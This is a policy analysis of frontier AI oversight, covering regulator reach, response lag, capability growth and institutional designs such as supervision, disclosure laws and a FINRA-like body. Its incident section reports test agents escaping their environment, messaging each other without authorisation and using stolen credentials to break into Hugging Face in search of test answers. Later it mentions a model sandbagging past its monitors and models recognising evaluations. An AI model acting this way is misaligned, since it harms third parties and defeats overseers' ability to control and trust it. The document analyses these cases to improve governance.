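A regulator has more power over a company that has something to lose in its territory. The AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the Commission a point of contact but doesn't guarantee that developers will pay fines. Those with European customers, offices and bank accounts probably will. If a developer has none of these, it can ignore the Commission, which then has to act against the European businesses that host or sell the model. China's measures go further and let the internet regulator ask other agencies to take technical action against foreign services that break its rules, which in practice means blocking them.

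Internal deployment limits even a domestic regulator's power. An order that delays a release doesn't stop the developer's own staff from using the model, so it may not protect anyone from theft of the model or loss of control over it. *Guardrails for growth* treats the lack of controls on internal use and training as a separate gap, and a law that gives a regulator power only over "release" or "placing on the market" will not close it.

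Published weights are the hardest case. A regulator can order the developer to take down its download page and tell hosting companies to remove their copies. But if 100,000 people have downloaded the files, 5,000 copies would remain even if the order eliminated 95% of them, and the people who ignore the order are likely to include those who want the model for something illegal. The committee observed that Chinese developers are publishing more and more open-weight models. Those developers are also outside Britain's reach.

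Under the inequality from the start of the section, the chance of harm needed to justify an order depends heavily on whether the model's weights have been published. Suppose again that the possible harm is $20 billion, and that an order costs $50 million whether it comes before publication or after. An order beforehand that would prevent 90% of the harm is worth making if the chance of harm exceeds about 0.3%. A takedown order afterwards that would prevent only 1% is worth making if the chance exceeds 25%. A regulator should therefore be willing to delay publication when the chance of harm is about 90 times lower than it would need to be to justify a takedown.

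Supporters of open weights reasonably reply that delay does more harm than reducing a developer's sales. Independent researchers use published weights to find flaws, and small companies and poorer countries use them because they can't afford the alternatives. Delay also achieves less if an equally capable model is already available to download. If a rival model would let attackers do most of the same damage, the order might prevent 5% of the harm instead of 90%, and the threshold would rise from 0.3% to 5%. A regulator considering a delay would therefore have to compare the new model with the best weights already available.

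## Acting in time as capabilities grow

Comparing a new model with the weights already online takes time, and developers keep working while officials do it. The response lag has four parts:

- detection, until somebody in a position to respond notices the first sign of a problem and sees that it matters
- assessment, until they know roughly how serious the problem is
- decision, until somebody orders or agrees to a change
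- effect, until the change reduces the danger

Detection is slow when the only evidence is in a company's logs, or when the people who see it don't understand it. Assessment is slow because good tests take time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's standard measurement of a model takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs should need only about a day, but staff also have to set up access, work out how to get the best from the model, restart runs that break and check for cheating. METR can't measure every model, and in mid-2026 it had no result for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

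Decisions slow down when the evidence is ambiguous, when the law requires a hearing, or when officials expect more blame for a serious mistake than for waiting. Even after a decision, engineers need time to build a fix, and customers need time to switch to another model.

When measuring how long a governance response takes, it is easy to stop counting too early. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI in physical machines such as robots, counts a response as substantive if, for example, it changes an enforceable obligation or starts a formal review. This definition excludes speeches and meetings, but it counts a review as soon as it starts, even though a review protects nobody until it leads to a change.

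### The July 2026 escape

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though agents running its public model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The dates up to OpenAI's disclosure come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

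| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in a training run reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, makes repairs and later resumes its tests |
| 10–12 July | Agents use stolen and exposed credentials to break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it begins stopping the tests |
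| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
| 2 August | The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin |

The agents first reached the internet on 26 May, 54 days before the alert. OpenAI began shutting down the tests the same day the alert came, so almost all of the delay was in detection. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' unauthorised messages to one another, which another team had seen in May.

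Only OpenAI could have prevented the break-in, because nobody outside the company knew that its agents were reaching the internet. Hugging Face could close its own systems and warn others, but it couldn't stop OpenAI's tests. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July publicly warned governments, but officials would not have known which company to question, because OpenAI itself didn't connect the attack to its agents until 20 July.

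The Commission gained its powers 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. If the powers had begun a month earlier, the Commission could have acted from 21 July to demand documents and, if necessary, restrictions on Sol. Its power over the research model would have been less clear, because the AI Act's duties mostly concern models on the EU market. Earlier powers would have helped the Commission investigate the incident but probably not prevent it. California's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents has the same limitation, even if this incident met the legal definition.

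The British and American testing bodies could have examined OpenAI's test environment beforehand, but only by invitation. Outside evaluators working inside the company in May might have noticed the agents' behaviour in the logs. But OpenAI's own staff saw some of this behaviour and missed its significance, so more observers would have helped only if they had known what to look for and whom to tell.

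### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023, were slow mainly in acting on problems they had already found. Seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. Many of its depositors held far more than the insured limit, so they had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

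In their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, supervisors noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but the bank failed first. They also spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement to make the bank improve its management of liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who wanted their money), but never delivered it. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for its peers.

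The bank's assets also grew from $71 billion to $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, doubling about every 15 months. This growth moved it into a category with stricter supervision, but changing supervisory teams and phasing in the tougher standards took time. Barr concluded that supervisors kept gathering evidence even though the weaknesses were already clear and growing. On 9 March, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion.

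Hindsight makes it easier to see which of the 31 findings mattered most. Barr also partly blamed a softer approach to supervision under earlier leaders, though supporters of that approach dispute this. But supervision was too slow, whoever was responsible. An AI regulator could reduce this kind of delay by giving every serious finding a deadline and sending it to a more senior official if the developer misses the deadline, unless supervisors can justify waiting.

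### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The response lag applies only once a body with staff and powers exists. Passing the law and building the institution take much longer, as the EU's AI Act shows.

| Stage | Date | Months since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the act | 21 April 2021 | – |
| Parliament and member states reach a political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 32 |
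| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 8 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 12 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 12 |

That is more than five years in all. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the proposal. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations. Thresholds based on training computation can also become outdated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers can now also improve a model's results by using more computation when it answers.

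Some of the five years was avoidable. Legislators chose to leave two years between the act's entry into force and the start of enforcement, which gave companies and officials time to prepare. A country also goes through most of this delay only once, whereas it faces the response lag with every new problem. Having a law therefore matters a great deal even if the first version is imperfect, provided that officials can update its details without starting again.

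### How far capabilities move during a delay

If a measured capability doubles every *d* months and the response takes *L* months, the capability at the frontier will have grown by a factor of

2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>

by the time the response takes effect. The best-known measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI agent completes half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reported that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025 in its original data. Its revised measurements, published in January 2026, gave about 4.3 months for models released since 2023. The last column below assumes a still faster pace.

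| Response lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 48 times | 256 times |

A body that responds within a month hardly needs to know which doubling time is right. Over two years, though, the choice of doubling time changes the projected growth of the frontier more than twentyfold, so a body that takes that long to respond can't sensibly plan for the models it will face. A regulator that wanted the frontier to grow by no more than half during its response would have about 2.5 months at the middle doubling time.

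The doubling time is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Over a 24-month delay, however, even a 10% error in the doubling time would change the middle figure from 48-fold growth to anywhere between 34-fold and 74-fold.

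The measure is also reaching its limits. METR warned in May 2026 that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and relied on estimates for the rest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure.

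### Why risk may not double too

A time horizon 2.6 times longer doesn't make a model 2.6 times as dangerous, or even 2.6 times as capable in an ordinary sense. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

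Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and scores that a computer can calculate, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the METR trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam says the gap is growing. These comparisons involve different kinds of task, so they don't show that METR's measurements are wrong, but they are a good reason not to treat its chart as a forecast of what a model could do to a hospital or a power grid.

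Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's study of Anthropic as a sign that little time remains before AI can fully automate its own improvement. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup was very uncertain, and faster research is not the same as greater risk.

Harm depends on every step an attacker must complete. If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a new model raises the chance at each step to 80%, the overall chance rises to about 33%, so a moderate improvement at each step makes the attack more than ten times as likely to work. But if one step is physical laboratory work that succeeds only 1% of the time, the attack can't succeed more than 1% of the time, however much the model helps with the other steps. The laboratory trial in which leading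 models barely helped novices complete the core tasks suggests that such bottlenecks can exist.

Defenders also improve as models do, and safeguards may already cover the new abilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about "control lag", in which important changes to AI systems arrive faster than anyone can assess them and respond. Control lag doesn't prove that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may cover a change or the developer may postpone it. The table of growth factors therefore shows how out of date an assessment may be, but it doesn't measure how much danger has built up.

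### Acting early or waiting for evidence

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to any new technology. The technology is easy to change at first, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *The Moral Check* (2026) applies this to frontier AI and argues that developers have usually moved on several generations by the time anyone formally identifies a failure.

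California's policy work uses a related idea, the "evidence dilemma". Ziosi and colleagues, like Collingridge, see a danger in waiting, which may leave society exposed to serious risks. The Californian version adds that a bad law can become hard to change too.

Supporters of waiting can point out that new methods have already weakened computation thresholds. A detailed rule written in 2023 might have required developers to run tests that their models now pass with ease, and companies would have built compliance departments around those tests. Waiting also lets one country learn from another's mistakes. Supporters of early action reply that some mistakes can't be undone. Nobody can recall published weights, and a government that waits for proof that a model can help cause a pandemic may not have that proof until a model has helped cause one.

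Waiting is useful only if it produces evidence, which it won't do if companies keep the relevant records to themselves. SB 53 tries to get round the dilemma by requiring disclosure and reporting, which should give legislators better information for later laws. Collingridge himself gave similar advice. Since people will make mistakes about new technologies, he wanted them to favour decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply.

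This suggests acting early on reporting and access, where a legislature can relax the rules later with little lost, and more slowly on detailed technical requirements. Irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model that may be unusually dangerous, are the exception, because a temporary delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release.

### Devices for shortening the lag

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) define control partly by time. Somebody must be able to prevent or interrupt an action while doing so can still change the outcome. They propose that developers publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. A developer that builds a system in six weeks but needs ten to check it would then have to explain what it does about the difference.

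Rosenbacke and colleagues also want people to set the conditions for stopping while everyone is calm. Their example is a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices fall by an amount set in advance. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, unless the fall happens near the end of the day. This rule works partly because nobody can dispute the level of the index.

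AI developers have set similar triggers for capabilities, though the measurements are less certain. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model meets this threshold when two conditions hold. Progress must be, or seem about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, not from other inputs such as more computation.

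Around the start of November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, thought the company had already crossed it. The threshold fell well inside METR's wide range for the acceleration, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence. Agreeing on a number didn't settle whether Anthropic had reached it, and Anthropic still makes that decision itself. A law could instead appoint an outside judge and specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. For example, the extra safeguards could apply until the developer shows that the model is below the threshold.

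Triggers must also leave time to respond. If the response takes *L* months and the capability doubles every *d* months, the trigger should be no higher than the dangerous level divided by 2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a body that needs one month should set its trigger at 85% of the dangerous level, and one that needs six months should set it at 38%. If the measurement might also be too low by a factor of 2.3, the slower body's trigger falls to about 17%. A trigger that low would cause many false alarms about harmless models, so a slow regulator has to choose between those and acting too late.

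The US Food and Drug Administration avoids some unnecessary reviews by letting manufacturers of AI medical devices get approval in advance for a defined range of changes. Any change outside that range needs a new review. An AI regulator could treat routine updates the same way, leaving its staff free to review the others. This would work less well for general-purpose models, because their new abilities often surprise even their developers.

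Short deadlines for reporting incidents speed up reports only after the deadline starts to run. In the July case, an immediate report on 19 July would have reached officials two days before OpenAI's public statement. A 15-day deadline running from the first sighting of unauthorised internet access in late May would have produced a report by mid-June, about four weeks before the break-in. Lawmakers could therefore list a few events that companies must report even if the events look minor. Officials would then receive many trivial reports, and might miss the same clue that OpenAI's staff missed.

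Review clauses help keep rules current, but their schedules can be slow. The AI Act requires a full evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that. At the middle pace above, a measured capability could grow about 2,300-fold in four years, although no one should expect any trend to hold that long. The act is more flexible about its computation threshold for models with systemic risk, which the Commission can change without a new law, although legislators can block the change. Letting regulators set the technical details while legislators set the aims is probably the most practical way to avoid another five-year wait.

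Interim orders let a regulator restrict something before it has finished assessing it, which shortens the lag by running two parts of it at once. The case for them depends on officials being willing to use them. EU competition law has long allowed interim measures, but when the Commission imposed them on the chipmaker Broadcom in October 2019, it had not done so for 18 years. Even then, the order came almost four months after the investigation opened. To work any faster, an emergency power over AI would need rehearsals and a standard of proof that can be met quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that the authority to stop a system is only a claim until somebody has used or tested that authority.

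### Can capability outgrow oversight?

All these devices assume that a competent body could check a model if it had enough time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) questions this. An overseer can force a company to disclose a trade secret. But if a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, even full access to its weights may not reveal what it will do in use. Rost cites evidence that frontier models recognise evaluations with close to 80% accuracy, and argues that once models are capable enough, good institutional design may no longer make up for staff who can't understand what they are checking.

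AI is harder to inspect than nuclear facilities, though nuclear inspection is often suggested as a model for overseeing it. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material without having to outsmart what they inspect. AI tests can show that a model has an ability, but can't prove that it lacks one.

Rost tested part of the argument by rating six arrangements on six qualities, including legitimacy, accountability and the ability to correct a system. Nuclear inspection is included only as an analogy. The other five arrangements are in order of the capability gap between the AI and its overseers.

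| Arrangement, from smallest gap to largest | Qualities "strained" or "failing", out of six |
|---|---|
| Algorithms used in criminal sentencing | 3 |
| FDA regulation of AI medical devices | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The pattern looks suggestive but is weak evidence, as Rost acknowledges. One person made all the ratings, and the weakest institutions oversee the most capable systems. The British institute "fails" on correction because it has no legal power to change or stop a model, and Parliament could fix that without understanding the model any better. Excluding the voluntary commitments leaves counts of 3, 1, 3 and 4, which hardly form a trend. The FDA, with strong legal powers and a long history, did best despite overseeing more complex systems than the sentencing courts.

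Rost names findings that would count against the argument. One would be a very capable system whose overseers could solve their problem simply by forcing disclosure. Another would be an arrangement that keeps accountability and correction strong despite a large capability gap.

The July incident gives some support to the sceptics. The agents wrote about what they were doing in their reasoning and in messages to one another, often in plain English, and investigators could read much of it afterwards. OpenAI's failure to connect evidence it already had was an ordinary institutional one. But the agents were not consistently trying to hide, so the case is weak evidence about a model that was. OpenAI's later finding that Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing is more worrying in that respect.

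A better test would repeat the experiment in which teams searched a model for a hidden goal. Researchers could plant similar flaws in successively more capable models and give equally skilled teams the same access and time. If the teams kept finding the flaws, perhaps with help from older, better-understood models, Rost's argument would look much weaker. If they found fewer flaws as the models became more capable, more staff and faster procedures would not be enough.

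Even then, a regulator could order a company to shut down a model without understanding how the model works, but it would lose the ability to tell which models need shutting down. It could put the burden of proof on developers and block any model that nobody can check. That would keep useful models off the market along with dangerous ones, and a developer might be no better able than the regulator to supply the proof.

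## Five ways to build the institution, compared

Oversight can also fail when the evidence is readable. In late May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed test agents reaching the internet without permission, but the company missed the significance, and in July agents broke into Hugging Face. The effect of such a warning depends on who has a right to hear it and who can act on it, and proposals for overseeing frontier AI differ widely on both.

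### Voluntary commitments as the baseline

Federal oversight in the United States rests mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give their internal oversight staff enough power, accept outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review reports on these controls. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment doesn't name any auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026).

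Under the commitment, an engineer's warning goes up through the company, and perhaps on to the board committee or an outside evaluator. Any manager along the way who wants to protect a launch can stop it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. The promise to strengthen oversight staff addresses this kind of failure, but a manager who ignores those staff still breaks no law.

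The government's part in the arrangement is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump’s AI task force starts work* (2026) describes its first formal meeting, on 15 October, where it asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules. One of the task force's vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

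That system could have helped in May, if OpenAI had recognised what it was seeing and chosen to report it. The task force's leaders have told companies that they won't tolerate "delayed notification", but haven't said what would happen to a company that delayed. The task force has until about 12 February 2027, 120 days after its first meeting, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It had apparently published no recommendations by early December.

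Supporters see the commitment as a first step. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but acknowledges unanswered questions. Wildeford makes the best argument for voluntary commitments in general in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which is that trying a practice voluntarily gives legislators evidence that it works before they make it compulsory. Airlines, for example, adopted safety practices through industry associations, and those practices later became the basis of federal rules.

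Critics doubt that the promises will survive competition. Shortly before the companies signed, Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* for stronger public control. An earlier Brookings article, *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, warned of a "race to the bottom" in which some companies cut corners unless enforceable standards apply to all of them. Thomas (2026) gives an example in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describing how Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

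Wildeford and the critics can both be right, because voluntary commitments are an easy way to find out whether a practice works but do little to make companies keep to it once it becomes expensive. Governments still collect them. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles", which grew out of a meeting with King Charles.

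### Supervisors assigned to each company

Bank supervisors can inspect a bank without first suspecting wrongdoing. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes giving officials the same power over AI developers. By law, companies could train models above a set amount of computation only if they accepted supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level. They would begin by spreading good practice from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

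In banking, dedicated teams of supervisors each get to know one company well. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Teams of that size for six AI developers would total 90 to 120 people. At the British institute's cost of roughly $320,000 per person, they would cost $29 million to $38 million a year. That is three to four times the American testing centre's budget but less than half the British institute's. A government could easily afford this, but it might not be able to hire enough suitable people.

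This design gives the May warning the shortest route to someone who could act on it. A supervisor assigned to OpenAI could have asked for every report of an agent leaving its test environment, questioned the team that saw it happen, and ordered a pause. The supervisor could have done this even if the event didn't meet a legal definition of an incident, and even though OpenAI never meant to release the research model. But the supervisor might still have acted slowly. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had similar access and spent more than seven months on an agreement they never delivered.

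Wills acknowledges several other dangers. Companies may not know how to comply when so much depends on an official's judgement, and officials may use that judgement arbitrarily or block useful products. Officials may also defer to the people they see every day, particularly those who could offer them much higher pay. Because supervisors hold several companies' secrets, hackers will want to break into the supervisors' systems.

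In the summer of 2026, the American government exercised discretion over frontier AI without settled procedures. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic, which temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models as a result. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies thought the demands were excessive for the problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Regular supervision might have made such demands more predictable, because officials would have learned about the models earlier and the companies would already have dealt with those officials. But the president could still direct how officials in an American agency used their discretion, and could dismiss leaders who resisted.

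Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three demanding conditions for using supervision. No other kind of regulation must be able to achieve the goal, the goal must matter more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision must have a real chance of working. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three. The first is the most doubtful, because most of the laws and private audits that might achieve the goal are too new to judge.

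Some developers may accept something close to this. Dario Amodei has suggested a framework resembling the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aviation, according to SiliconANGLE. The 737 MAX case shows that such a regulator can have strong powers and still not understand what a company's engineers know.

### Disclosure laws with state checks

California, New York and Illinois leave companies to design their own safety practices, but require them to explain those practices and report when something goes wrong. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must:

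- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks
- publish a report when it releases a new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

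The law also protects employees who warn the authorities about serious dangers. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act has a similar structure but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Its fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit, starting in 2028.

Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step. They think California will have to strengthen the field of outside evaluators, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. One of them has since joined Anthropic, a developer the law covers, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law.

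Incident reporting would probably have missed the May warning. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control of a model if it causes death or injury, and deception of the developer if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An incident in which agents reach the internet without hurting anyone probably doesn't qualify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) cites a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act that found three related gaps. Developers don't have to report near misses. Nobody adds up related incidents that are each too small to report. And there is no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible.

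A worried engineer could have gone directly to the authorities, if the danger seemed serious enough for the law to protect them. The quarterly summaries might also have mentioned the agents. Either way, a state official would have had to recognize the significance of something OpenAI's own staff had missed. The official could have asked questions and perhaps sought a penalty, but couldn't have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests. Fines of this size are too small to outweigh the profit from an early launch.

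Illinois's audits should improve the states' expertise, but an annual audit is slow. If a measured capability doubles every 4.3 months, it grows about sevenfold between audits. The audits' value will also depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. If developers do both, Illinois will repeat the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

The state laws do have the advantage that the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are separately elected, so a developer can't escape scrutiny by winning over one administration. Congress could end that advantage by overriding the laws.

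### A self-regulatory body like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and fines them. The brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, oversees it. On 14 July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar body for AI.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the money, enough to hire leading specialists and pay for large-scale testing. The body would set benchmarks for what counts as a "frontier" model, and the scheme would cover any model that reached them, wherever its developer was based and whether or not its weights were public. Less capable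 models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests about every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers couldn't train for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies, though this would probably need an exemption from competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

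The proposal won wide support within the industry. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter and quotes approving remarks from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred the proposal to direct government control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous.

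A company that delays a model for safety loses customers to one that doesn't, but a rule that binds every company removes much of that disadvantage. Thomas therefore argues for letting the industry write binding rules under government oversight. This argument works only once the rules are binding, so during Hassabis's voluntary phase a company could still gain by skipping the review. Kahn quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, along with independent audits.

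FINRA's record is a reason for caution. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but applied the label to none in the first year. According to Kahn, the consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

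An AI version of FINRA would be less protected from its members' influence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* credits FINRA's legitimacy partly to its thousands of members and its public-interest directors. An AI body funded equally by six developers would depend on each for a sixth of its budget. The article suggests admitting hospitals, financial companies and public-interest groups as a second class of member. These members could complain publicly, or to a government overseer, if the body rejected their advice.

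Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy proposed a more thorough remedy. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. They accept that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable choice, but would divide its work into three parts with separate funding.

| Work | Who would pay or do it |
|---|---|
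| Defining "safe" and "tested" | Only money from outside the AI industry would pay for this |
| Building shared test equipment | AI companies would pay, through an engineering body |
| Testing the models | Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND working with a civil rights group |

They would also put each company's funding and the access it grants into one multi-year agreement, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. Access would include models the company used only internally. Hassabis's proposal badly needs this addition, because its reviews take place before release. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released, so OpenAI would have had no reason to submit it under his proposal.

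Secrecy is another problem FINRA never had to solve. A body that tests every leading model before release will discover things that foreign spies want to know. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose agreeing in advance which results the public could see, which would go only to the developer and which the government would classify. They worry that officials will otherwise classify more and more. They also want early test results to carry a warning that confidence in them is provisional.

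A compulsory version might act slowly in an emergency. In 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If courts treated an AI body the same way, its order to halt a model might also have to wait for review by a government agency, which would answer to the president.

The Trump administration has seriously considered the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal, and officials circulated a draft executive order. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* then reported that work on the order had stopped. The idea could return through the Super Intelligence Force. In October, Nguyen expected Clayton, who oversaw FINRA as chair of the SEC, to give the six companies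 implicit approval to set up their own body. An executive order could encourage such a body, but making its tests a condition of sale would almost certainly require an act of Congress.

### Private verifiers with a public licence

A government could license several private bodies, called independent verification organisations, instead of relying on a single industry body. These organisations would check AI systems against requirements, and Kalkar and colleagues insist that somebody else set those requirements. Lawmakers would decide which systems need checking, based on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be. A public or independent body would decide who qualifies as a verifier, and the verifier would report whether a system met the requirements.

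The need for a check would depend on both the model and how people use it. A company might need a verifier if it uses a model to screen job applicants, but not if it uses the same model to draft emails. Most current proposals focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and Kalkar and colleagues think this is too narrow. Their broader version would find harms that frontier testing misses but would also spread the few competent evaluators over many more systems.

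Legislators have moved quickly.

| Law or proposal | What it does |
|---|---|
| California SB 813 (passed September 2026) | Lets organisations earn official designation as verifiers; verifiers need it by 2028, but developers don't have to hire one |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (passed May 2026) | Starts a pilot with up to five verifiers |
| Virginia HB 797 (enacted April 2026) | Enables a state commission to study the idea |
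| Ohio HB 628 (proposed) | Would create a voluntary licence |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (federal discussion draft) | Would have the American testing centre, then called CAISI, license most of the verifiers that assess frontier models |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed in Congress) | Would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months |

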